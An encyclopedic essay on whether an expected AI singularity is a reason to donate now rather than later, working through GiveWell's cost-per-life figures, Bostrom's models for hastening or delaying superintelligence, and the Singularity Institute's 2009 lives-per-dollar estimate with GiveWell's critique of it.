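# Whether a Coming Technological Singularity Is a Reason to Give to Charity Now

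## The argument for giving before a singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves itself, or speeds up research, so much that technology and society change far faster than before. Some donors expect one within decades or even years. They conclude that money spent beforehand might change when the singularity comes, who directs it or what form it takes, and that nobody will have that chance afterwards. If they are right, a gift to work aimed at influencing the singularity may do more good than a gift to a malaria charity, and the donor should make it soon.

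The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He chose the word because he thought people would then have to discard their existing models of the world. John von Neumann had used it decades earlier for the acceleration of technical progress in general, but Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essential part. Many later writers use the term more loosely, for any period in which AI greatly speeds up research.

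Most of them expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The British mathematician I. J. Good was the first to describe it, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966), a paper that later writers usually date to 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and machines would soon be far more intelligent than humans. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI is now called takeoff, and much depends on whether it takes days or decades.

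### What near-term aid buys

The alternative use for the money is near-term aid, such as malaria nets or cash transfers, which benefits living people within years. Its cost is unusually well documented, largely because of GiveWell, an American organisation that evaluates charities and directs donations to them. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (September 2025) puts the average cost of saving a life at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for seasonal malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives that bring infants to vaccination clinics in northern Nigeria, and $5,500 for malaria nets. A reasonable round figure is $5,000 per life, so $10,000 saves two lives.

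The figure is less certain than it looks. The averages cover grants from 2022 to 2024, and costs vary widely between places. For vitamin A alone, GiveWell has given a range of $1,000 to $8,500 per life. In describing its methods, GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough" and warns donors against taking them literally. Its yearly totals are not an independent check, because the dollar total covers all grants while the count of lives covers only grants that aim mainly at preventing deaths. GiveWell (2026) reports that it directed $427 million in 2025 and expects the programmes to save an additional 86,000 lives. That works out at almost exactly $5,000 each, but the agreement is partly luck.

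The average cost of saving a life also differs from the cost of saving the next one. GiveWell funds a programme only if it expects the money to do a certain multiple of the good it would do as extra spending power for people living on $2.15 a day. *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) explains that GiveWell lowered this threshold from eight times to six times this year because it expects more money. Most of what it funds is still well above the threshold, but a dollar spent at the threshold now does a quarter less good than before.

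### The five premises

Two more terms are necessary before the argument can stand in full. Leverage is the expected good done by one more unit of money or work, given a particular time or scenario. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of what the future could have been. The argument then runs:

1. A singularity is likely enough, and soon enough, to plan for.
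2. How it goes will settle much of the future, and the result will be hard to reverse.
3. Money spent beforehand can change how it goes.
4. The next dollar spent in this way does more expected good than the next dollar of near-term aid.
5. The chance shrinks later, so that a dollar held back does less good than a dollar given now, even after it has earned a return.

Premise 1 concerns timelines, the estimates of when AI able to cause a singularity will arrive. Their record is mixed at best. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century, and he was wrong; Vinge's predicted window has four years left. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the evidence supports relying on a singularity at all. But "likely enough" has no fixed threshold. A donor who thinks the stakes are enormous will plan for a small probability, so how likely a singularity must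 be to satisfy premise 1 depends on premises 2 to 4.

The obvious support for premise 2 is that some outcomes cannot be undone. Vinge listed physical extinction among them and thought it might not be the most frightening, since machines could also come to relate to humans as humans now relate to animals. Donors in this field worry most about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. The premise also covers good outcomes that last. Someone who believes that later generations could repair most mistakes should reject the premise and much of the argument's urgency.

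Vinge was divided on premise 3. He held that nobody could prevent the singularity, because each advance in automation brings such a great economic and military advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Yet he also wrote that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", and compared them with whoever sets off an avalanche. He conceded in the same passage that the right nudge may not be clear. This matters because a donor needs to know whether a gift would do good or harm, as well as whether it would have any effect. MichaelA (2020), in *Crucial questions about optimal timing of work and donations*, points out that the more decisions a person can influence, the more harm a mistake can do, for instance by fixing a poor policy in place or crowding out better efforts.

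GiveWell's figure is relevant to premise 4. If a singularity might kill everyone, and only the roughly eight billion people alive today are counted, a $10,000 gift would match near-term aid if it cut the probability of that outcome by one in four billion, because both would save two lives in expectation. At the same rate, $1 billion would have to cut the risk by 0.0025 percentage points. Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority, makes the required reduction much smaller because it also counts all the people who might live later. The required reduction looks small on either view, which explains much of the argument's appeal. But the vitamin A estimate draws on eleven large randomised trials, and no trial can show whether a given grant changed the risk of extinction by one in four billion, or even whether it raised or lowered that risk.

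Premise 5 has to be that leverage falls faster than money grows, not only that it falls. MichaelA gives the example of Bob, who believes his leverage over the future is declining but still invests for ten years, because he expects his donation to grow by more than enough to make up for the decline. Leverage can also rise, because the opportunity to work on some problems has not arrived yet. Nobody in the sixteenth century, for example, could have done much about the uses of quantum computing. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that now is probably not the most influential time. He disputes the claim, which many call the hinge of history, that people alive today can do more good with direct spending than people at almost any other time.

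### What a gift could change

"How it goes" in premises 2 and 3 covers three different things, and donors who agree that they should influence the singularity may want quite different changes.

A donor could try to make a singularity arrive earlier or later. Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. A donor who agrees could pay for an AI laboratory's computing time. One who wants more years to prepare could fund a campaign for a legal cap on the computing power used to train a model.

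Direction means who controls the singularity, and for which ends. A donor might pay a lawyer to draft a statute that stops any company or official from having sole control of the most capable systems, and to argue for it before legislators. The statute could affect who controls the singularity without changing its date or the technology.

The nature of a singularity means the kind of system that people build and the speed of takeoff. Vinge distinguished AI proper from intelligence amplification, in which computers and networks extend human minds until the combination is superhuman. He thought amplification was probably easier, and one of the projects he proposed for it was software that combines human intuition with machine search on hard optimisation problems. Funding that project would be an attempt to make the first superhuman intelligence partly human. Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk,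 devotes a section of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* to another difference of this kind, whether an intelligence explosion is local or distributed, which roughly means whether it happens inside one project or across many.

A single gift can affect more than one of these. A cap on computing power might both delay the singularity and slow the takeoff, but if only one country adopted it, developers elsewhere could take the lead. Vinge's remark about competition is a warning that a donor who helps delay the singularity may also change who ends up in control.

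### What to fund and when to give

The conclusion "give to singularity work now" combines a claim about which cause to support with a claim about when to give. Let S₀ and Sₜ be the good that a dollar does in singularity work today and in t years, let A₀ and Aₜ be the same for near-term aid, and let r be the yearly return on investments. Premise 4 is that S₀ > A₀, which compares the two causes today. Premise 5 is that S₀ > (1 + r)ᵗ × Sₜ, which compares giving to singularity work now with investing the money and giving it in t years. Either premise can be true without the other. If premise 5 is read as applying to whichever cause the donor prefers, there are four possible combinations.

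| | Giving later does less good (5 holds) | Giving later does more good (5 fails) |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity work does more good than aid (4 holds) | Fund singularity work now | Invest, then fund singularity work |
| Aid does at least as much good (4 fails) | Give near-term aid now | Invest, then give near-term aid |

Suppose a donor with $10,000 accepts premises 1 to 4 but rejects premise 5. She thinks a dollar of singularity work does three times as much good as a dollar of aid, so giving today would be worth six lives. If she invests the money at an assumed 5 per cent a year, she will have about $16,300 after ten years. If leverage is unchanged, giving that sum will be worth nearly ten lives, so she should wait. Investing now in order to make a larger or better informed gift later is called patient philanthropy. Waiting is better as long as a dollar in ten years does more than about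 61 per cent of the good it does today.

She risks the singularity coming first. If her money would then be useless and leverage otherwise stays constant, waiting ten years does more good only if she puts the chance of a singularity in that time below about 39 per cent. Premise 5 therefore depends on premise 1, and donors who disagree only about timelines can reach opposite decisions. Waiting also carries more ordinary risks. MichaelA's other example, Alice, believes that $1,000 would do more good in ten years but gives it now because she fears that her values will drift. Julia Wise's *Giving now vs. later* lists that worry first among the reasons to give now and mentions a partial remedy, a donor-advised fund, which commits the money to charity before the donor chooses where it will go. The donor can also give part of the sum each year.

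A donor might accept premise 5 but reject premise 4, perhaps because he believes that a singularity is near but sees nothing that $10,000 could do about it. For him, the narrow form of premise 5 implies only that a poor option is getting worse. He has reason to give near-term aid now only if waiting would also reduce the good his aid does, even after investment returns. In the notation above, this means that A₀ > (1 + r)ᵗ × Aₜ.

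There is a fair case that a coming singularity is a reason to give now. If it goes well, the people a donor would have helped may no longer need him, and if it ends in catastrophe, his savings will help nobody. If he has $10,000, he can save about two lives today, or buy about 1,700 nets at GiveWell's price of $6 each. Held for ten years at 5 per cent, the money would save a little over three lives at today's cost per life. But if he sees an even chance that the need or the people will be gone by then, the expected number drops to about 1.6, so he should give now. For donors in his position, GiveWell recommends its All Grants Fund, which also supports work beyond its top charities. The case weakens if he expects a singularity that leaves the poorest people poor, because the larger sum could still help them.

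At least one very large funder reasons partly in this way. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains why the grantmaker and its partner Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, raised their commitment for the year from $175 million. Their main reason is that they expect much more money for global health in the coming years, and lives are cheaper to save before it arrives. AI is a secondary reason. Transformative AI, "if navigated safely", could make the world far richer and reduce the need for aid, so they would spend a fixed budget for global health sooner. They have not given up on premise 4, since Coefficient Giving is also expanding its work on AI. But their AI-related reason for giving sooner is that the need for aid may shrink, and a donor can accept that while doubting that anyone's influence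 over AI is shrinking.

Eight cases test different parts of the argument. Nick Bostrom's work on whether to hasten or delay superintelligence bears on premise 2 and the timing part of premise 3. The Singularity Institute's appeal for donations and GiveWell's assessment of it test premises 3 and 4. Thorstad criticizes premise 1, and MacAskill's argument about influential times targets premise 5. Donors who choose near-term aid because superintelligence may be near accept premise 1 and reject premise 4. Two donors' giving schedules apply premise 5 when the date is uncertain. The research group Forethought asks how much premise 3 depends on early, middle or late arrival. The 2026 dispute over saving money for the intelligence explosion also concerns premise 5.

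## Bostrom on whether to hasten or delay superintelligence

A donor who wants to hasten or delay a singularity first has to know which would be better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given two answers that look opposed, mostly because he counts different people's lives in each. In 2003 he argued that a small gain in safety would justify a delay of millions of years. In 2026 he argued that people alive today should often accept a high risk of catastrophe rather than wait more than a few years for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

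### Lives lost per second

Stars give off energy whether or not anyone uses it. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people that energy could support if an advanced civilisation settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way. He assumed 10¹³ stars, computers around each star that perform 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain that performs about 10¹⁷. If a computer can simulate a mind with a life worth living, the number of people alive at one time could be

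10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If each simulated mind lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay means about 3 × 10²⁸ fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. He also gives a figure for biological humans alone. With ten billion around each star, there would be 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

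Despite these figures, Bostrom argues against haste, because humanity might go extinct before it settles anything. The figures make haste attractive to total utilitarians, who hold that an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, no matter who enjoys it or when. By their standard, a donor who brought settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any other philanthropist.

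Bostrom claims that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. He doesn't show the calculation, but it is short. Suppose that a settled civilisation would last T years and produce the same value v in each, and that humanity has probability p of getting that far. The expected value is p × v × T. Raising p by one percentage point adds 0.01 × v × T, and a delay of d years subtracts p × v × d. The gain equals the loss when d = 0.01 × T ÷ p. Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion and p is 1, d is 10 million years, and a lower p makes d larger. Any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so Bostrom concludes that a total utilitarian should simply minimise existential risk.

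The number of lives per second cancels out of the calculation. It helps to show that space settlement matters more than other causes, but it doesn't affect the choice between speed and safety, which depends on T. If a settled civilisation lasted only 10,000 years, a percentage point would be worth about a century of delay. Discounting matters even more. A donor who discounts by 1 per cent a year and puts p at 50 per cent should accept a delay of only about two years for that percentage point, instead of 20 million, though Bostrom is right that the loss from delay could stay enormous with some discounting. The calculation also assumes that waiting is safe. If other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, ten or twenty years of waiting would cancel the gain.

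Bostrom recognised in 2003 that the answer changes on a person-affecting view, which holds that extinction is bad because it harms existing people, not because it prevents new people from existing. If no one alive today could live to see space settlement, extinction would cost each of them about 40 years of life, a disaster he placed in the same range as world poverty and disease. But a singularity or a breakthrough against ageing might let some of them live that long, and he thought it would be overconfident to put the chance below about 1 per cent. Someone with this view should therefore care about speed as well, and weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe kills everyone.

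### The 2026 model

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) quantifies the choice between hastening and delaying superintelligence. The reasoning is more than twenty years old, though Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) calls the paper "a striking evolution in his thinking". The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27* record the same point from his 2014 book, that the person-affecting perspective favours speed.

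Bostrom counts only people now alive because he thinks the whole problem is too complicated to analyse at once. He sets aside the impersonal perspective, which also counts everyone who might exist later, and what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens and simulated worlds. He had planned to cover the impersonal perspective, but in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he warns that this work "might never get done".

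Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the disease will kill the patient, just as about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. The simplest version of his model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If the probability of failure is x, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x can be as high as 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

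A version with timing allows people to wait for a safer launch. Until the launch they die at a rate m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year, and after a successful one at a rate m₁ of 1/1,400. The risk that a launch today would kill everyone is p₀. Safety research cuts that risk by a fraction g each year, so after t years it is p₀ × (1 − g)ᵗ. If r = −ln(1 − g), life expectancy is highest with

best delay = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)].

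A negative result means that an immediate launch is best.

If the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, then r = −ln(0.9) = 0.1054. The numerator is 0.5 × (0.025 + 0.1054) = 0.0652, and the denominator is 0.025 − 0.0007 = 0.0243. Their ratio is 2.68, and dividing its natural logarithm, 0.987, by 0.1054 gives a wait of 9.4 years. By then the launch risk has fallen to 18.6 per cent, but about 21 per cent of the people alive at the start have died. A person alive today has a 64 per cent chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 50 per cent if the launch is immediate. Life expectancy is about 910 years instead of 700. Each further year of waiting would lose about as many people to ordinary causes as it saved from a failed launch, roughly two in a hundred.

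Bostrom gives these best delays for other values:

| Yearly cut in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast research makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow research makes it pointless unless the risk is extreme. (For a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, the paper has 14.3 years, but its own formula gives 31.4, so this is probably a misprint.)

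Other assumptions also change the result. In the case worked above, discounting future years by 3 per cent lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the delay falls to 6.7 years. It rises to 8.4 years if, in addition, people value each extra year less the more years they already have. Quality of life has a limited effect, because once the benefit is large enough, only the chance of getting it matters. With the same discounting, no improvement in quality would bring the delay below about 3.6 years. An earlier launch suits people who are old, ill or poor, and Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the delay.

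Bostrom's practical advice comes from a two-stage version of his model. The first stage lasts until developers can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans at most kinds of work. In the second, they may pause before deploying it fully. Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after AGI arrives, when researchers can study the real system. In one scenario AGI is five years away, and research cuts the risk by 5 per cent a year until then, at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the next four months, and more slowly afterwards. With an initial risk of 50 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years. If someone could also speed up development, it would be best to skip the five years and still pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends heavily on safety research speeding up when AGI arrives, and he offers reasons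 to expect this but no measurements.

### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of hiding behind a disclaimer that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. Häggström holds him responsible for publishing the case for haste first and postponing the rest. He also doubts that the model reflects what people want. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would find the question mad rather than name even 1 per cent. He thinks that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

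Bostrom answered similar objections when *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was discussed on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Jan Kulveit argued that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that the surgery analogy ignores the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. He added that concern for one's children favours delay, while concern for one's parents favours speed. He said the patient presumably still makes the final decision, which the analysis can inform. But he accepted that a wish for the world not to end belongs in the impersonal analysis, which he has not done.

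Another commenter objected that the choice of ethical framework determines the answer in advance. Bostrom replied that governments care much more about their current citizens than about all possible future people, and that his earlier papers rested on a view even further from ordinary politics. This is a good defence of studying the person-affecting view, but it does not show that the results would hold if people cared a little about the future. A third commenter tested this by supposing that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the case worked above, they would then wait 19.6 years instead of 9.4, and the launch risk would fall from 18.6 to 6.3 per cent. Few people care about the future less than that, so the answer is quite fragile.

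Two commenters called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, but a higher figure would change the result little. If a successful launch made people immortal, the best delay in the same case would fall only to 9.1 years. If success added only 20 years of life, however, the best delay would be about 19.5 years. The model also leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. The risk of these fates would favour waiting if a delay reduced it. Bostrom agreed with one commenter that progress in life extension or in cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would favour waiting too.

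### Whose lives count, and how fast the risk falls

Bostrom has not published a matching calculation for total utilitarianism, but his formula is easy to adapt. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) had already weighed the risk of a launch against the risk that something else destroys humanity first. In such a model, the 2.5 per cent of people who die each year no longer count against waiting, but the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, h, does. The best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to h ÷ (h + r). The table below applies this to an initial risk of 50 per cent. Its last row assumes no other extinction risk and a future of a billion years, so the only loss from waiting is the years of delay.

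| What counts | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy of people alive today | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Humanity's survival, with a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes | 170 years | 38 years | 8 years |
| Total value of a billion-year future | 1,500 years | 170 years | 28 years |

The longest figures in the table can't be taken literally, because research is unlikely to keep cutting the risk at a constant rate for centuries, but the table still shows where the views disagree. If the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, a donor who counts only people alive today should oppose even a short delay, while a total utilitarian should favour one. At 10 per cent a year, both should want several years of delay and disagree only about how many. Even the total utilitarian would not wait anything like 10 million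 years. That is the longest delay that cutting the risk by one percentage point could justify, and any research that works would achieve that cut much sooner. If the risk does not fall with time, delay is no use on any of these views, unless a launch is so dangerous that it should never happen.

### Paying for a later date or a safer launch

A gift can aim to change the date, or to make superintelligence safer whenever it arrives. The difference is large even if the donor counts only people alive today. In the case worked above, the average change in life expectancy would be:

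| Launch without the gift | Gift delays it by one year | Gift cuts the launch risk by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Today | +52 years | +14 years |
| In 9.4 years | −1 year | +11 years |
| In 15 years | −11 years | +10 years |

The same campaign for delay could do great good or some harm, depending on when superintelligence would arrive, which nobody knows. Safety work helps in every row of the table, and it also helps on the total view, where each percentage point of risk reduction is worth far more. A donor who is unsure whose lives count therefore has a stronger reason to fund safety than delay, although the table omits the cost of each. Whether safety work beats malaria nets for people alive today depends on its cost, and how much a donor can achieve may also depend on the arrival date.

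Safety work may affect when superintelligence is launched as well as how dangerous it is. A developer who learns that the risk has halved may launch sooner. Binder warns that selfish actors who value their own survival have reason to accept larger risks than would be best for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

A donor who still prefers to fund delay has to consider how it would happen. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one. Work may move to less careful countries or to the military, and if computing power keeps improving during the pause, progress may be more abrupt afterwards. He finds one kind of pause relatively attractive, in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because it ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts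 current leads at only a few months. For longer pauses, he suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. On his account, a donor would do better to help prepare for such a pause late in AI development than to campaign for one now.

A donor can also fund safety tests without first deciding whether an earlier or a later launch is better. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, tests lengthen the average wait after AGI arrives from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the average launch risk from 20.2 to 17.3 per cent. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk by 1.5 percentage points, but people are still better off on average because safe systems launch sooner and dangerous ones later. The tests help only if the people who decide on deployment are willing and able to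 act on the results.

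## The Singularity Institute's appeal for donations and GiveWell's assessment

Bostrom's models show what a safer launch would be worth, but not how much a donor would have to spend to bring it about. In 2009 Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, estimated that $100 of funding would save about 800 lives. The institute was a small American charity that worked on making advanced AI safe. Her estimate works out to eight lives per dollar, 40,000 times as many as malaria nets save at $5,000 per life. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, did not believe figures of this kind and declined to recommend the institute. By 2016 he had changed his mind about AI safety as a cause, but his view of the institute had changed much less.

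### Eight lives per dollar

Salamon gave the closing talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. She wanted to persuade people to write down rough numbers before they make important decisions, and she used AI as her example. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a forum post that her talk inspired, lists four of her inputs:

| Input | Probability |
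|---|---|
| People eventually build AI, unless something else kills them first | 80% |
| AI without safeguards kills everyone | 80% |
| People manage to create safeguards | 40% |
| Current work is what saves them | 30% |

The product is 7.7 per cent, which Salamon gave as 7. With seven billion people then alive, a 7 per cent chance of saving everyone saves an expected 490 million lives. Her result of eight lives per dollar implies that she divided this by about $60 million. She also claimed 800 lives per half-day of work, which implies dividing by about 600,000 half-days, or about 1,200 years of full-time work.

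The 7 per cent is the chance that AI would have killed everyone but work already under way prevents it. In a live report from the conference, The New Atlantis (2009) guessed that it was the chance of the world ending. On Salamon's inputs, that chance is 38 per cent, the probability that AI arrives, is deadly without safeguards and meets none (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6).

Salamon told her audience, "Don't trust this calculation too much", because it contained many simplifications and guesses. She advised anyone who thought the stakes might be high to redo it more carefully. But she also said that she had discussed it with many people and that the bargain seemed robust. She thought a slow takeoff might make the figure ten times lower, but that the price would still be extraordinarily good.

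Her confidence is understandable. Her estimate would fall to the level of malaria nets only if each of the four probabilities were about 14 times too high. The chance that people ever build AI, for instance, would have to be under 6 per cent instead of 80. Halving every input would still give one life saved for every two dollars.

Even so, the calculation does not show how much good a donor's next dollar would do. Salamon divided the benefit of a whole body of work by its whole cost, which gives an average. If the most useful research would go ahead without the donor's gift, that gift could do far less good than the average. Her defenders later added that her estimate covered work towards a good singularity in general, of which the institute did only a part. That is a fair reading of the inputs, but her slide gave the figure per $100 of funding, and The New Atlantis reported that she ended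 by urging people to fund AI research and the institute.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a donation does harm. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* reworks it for two kinds of AI. If intelligence is "clean", meaning that researchers can reason about it mathematically, Salamon's 7 per cent applies, but the post gives that case only a 20 per cent chance, so it contributes 1.4 per cent. The post gives "messy" AI, which develops by experiment, a 60 per cent chance and more pessimistic inputs, so it contributes about 2 per cent. The institute worked on clean AI. If its supporters discouraged safety work on messy AI and messy AI came first, a donation could lead to deaths. One reader replied that most academics already worked on messy AI, so extra work on clean AI was probably worth more. The response was that very few of those academics were trying to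 make messy AI safe.

Another forum post, *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, estimated how many lives a different plan would save per dollar. It assumes that AI carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, that 30 per cent of researchers don't yet take safety seriously but could be convinced, that 100 good papers in the right journals would persuade them, and that each paper costs $100,000. On these assumptions, $10 million cuts the risk by three percentage points. The post puts this at a little over two lives per dollar and calls the result suspiciously enormous, but its own inputs give 21 lives per dollar. An error of this size doesn't change the conclusion when an estimate beats the alternative by a factor of many thousands, so nobody has much reason to look for it.

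A few years after the talk, Salamon wrote that the issue seemed more complicated than it had in 2009. Her estimate of what donations achieve was lower but still high, and she said she would not call any particular calculation robust.

### GiveWell's note of 2010 and Pascal's mugging

After several readers asked GiveWell about the institute, Karnofsky responded in June 2010 with a short note, GiveWell's *Singularity Summit*. He thought AI carried enormous risks and possible benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor. He planned to learn more and to attend that year's summit.

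Most of the arguments in the later dispute already appear in the comments under the note. Paul Crowley asked whether any charity for living people could compete with even a small reduction in existential risk, at least for donors who value total well-being. Karnofsky agreed with the point taken literally, but saw "an enormous gulf" between it and the conclusion that donors should support existential risk charities. He had yet to hear of a project that he expected to improve humanity's chances by more than a negligible amount. Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what would happen if a charity that tried to reduce the risk ended life instead.

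Karnofsky also objected that the arguments for these charities sounded as though they would be equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposed project and the people carrying it out. He had more trust in projects that were expected to produce tangible results in the short or medium term, because the actual results would help correct mistakes.

He also said he did not want to fall for Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky invented in 2007. The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. In the thought experiment, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm a vast number of people if he doesn't get it. The victim thinks the story is almost certainly false, but however small a probability she gives it, the stranger can name a number of people so large that paying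 seems worth it in expectation. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the calculation, though they disagree about what.

Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, replied that a small probability of success does not by itself make an argument a case of Pascal's mugging. A vote in an American swing state has about a one in ten million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet few people call voting irrational for that reason. An effort with the same chance of cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would cut the risk by one in a billion on average. Beckstead thought a lifetime of well-chosen donations could plausibly achieve that reduction.

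If he is right, the donation is not a case of Pascal's mugging, but that doesn't show it does more good than buying malaria nets. Counting only the seven billion people then alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving everyone is worth seven lives in expectation, which GiveWell's top charities would save for about $35,000. Many donors give more than that in a lifetime. Beckstead's argument therefore depends on either a larger effect or counting the lives of future generations to support the premise that a dollar of singularity work does more good than a dollar of aid.

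Karnofsky accepted the point about small probabilities. He wrote that he would pay to avert a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the number. He used the word "mugging" for a story with no serious evidence behind it, where he had no sense of the probability except that it was very low. Beckstead answered that people can often be sure of a lower bound on a probability even when they can't name the probability itself. For example, he could not say how likely copper prices were to do very well over the next 30 years, but he was confident the chance was at least one in a thousand.

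They disagreed about whether the institute's chance of success had such a lower bound. Karnofsky was not comfortable placing it above any threshold, but he conceded that someone confident that it exceeded 0.01 per cent should reach a different conclusion. If success means saving seven billion people and costs the $60 million implied by Salamon's figures, a 0.01 per cent chance would save a life for under $90. The case for donating therefore depends almost entirely on whether a donor can defend a number like 0.01 per cent, and in 2010 neither side offered evidence that would settle that question.

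### How much a rough estimate should count

In the summer of 2011, the Singularity Institute (2011) asked for donations again. A group of supporters promised to match every gift until the end of August, up to $125,000, so the institute hoped to raise $250,000 for research and its next summit. It quoted Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder and a donor, who called supporting the institute "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy". It also listed its recent work, such as its annual summit and help for the philosopher David Chalmers with a paper on the singularity. Its plans for the coming year included three chapters in an academic book and a document of open research problems.

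Readers of the appeal soon brought up Salamon's figure of eight lives per dollar. Peter Wildeford, who later co-founded the research group Rethink Priorities, wrote that he would give his money to the institute if the figure was true. Another reader thought a rough calculation with such a result was probably wrong. At Salamon's rate, $250,000 would save two million lives, and nothing on the institute's list of achievements would have helped a donor check that.

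Karnofsky had meanwhile set out a general objection to such estimates in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). His simplest example is a choice between two restaurants, one with three reviews that average 5 stars and the other with 200 that average 4.75. Most people would pick the second, because three reviews are weak evidence. A beer-rating website dealt with the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to each beer's real ones. That formula gives the restaurant with three reviews a score of 3.97 and the one with 200 a score of 4.70.

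The imaginary reviews are a prior, meaning what someone believes before seeing the evidence. Karnofsky argued that donors need one too. Suppose that a donor's prior for a charity has centre μ and spread s, that somebody's estimate of its value is e, and that the error in this estimate has spread k. If both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, the donor should believe

adjusted value = (μ ÷ s² + e ÷ k²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ k²).

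Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. The formula averages the prior and the estimate, giving each less weight the more uncertain it is. The result is close to the estimate when the estimate is precise, and close to the prior when the estimate is very rough.

Charities differ by factors rather than by fixed amounts, so it makes sense to apply the formula to logarithms. Karnofsky gave no numbers for the institute, but an illustration is easy to construct. Let the prior have a median of one life per $5,000 and a spread of one factor of ten, so that about two-thirds of charities save a life for between $500 and $50,000. Let Salamon's estimate have a spread of four factors of ten, so that the truth could easily be 10,000 times lower or higher. The base-10 logarithm of lives saved per dollar is −3.70 for the prior and 0.90 for the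 estimate, and the formula gives

(−3.70 ÷ 1 + 0.90 ÷ 16) ÷ (1 ÷ 1 + 1 ÷ 16) = −3.43,

or one life per $2,700. The estimate was 40,000 times as good as malaria nets, and after the adjustment it is less than twice as good.

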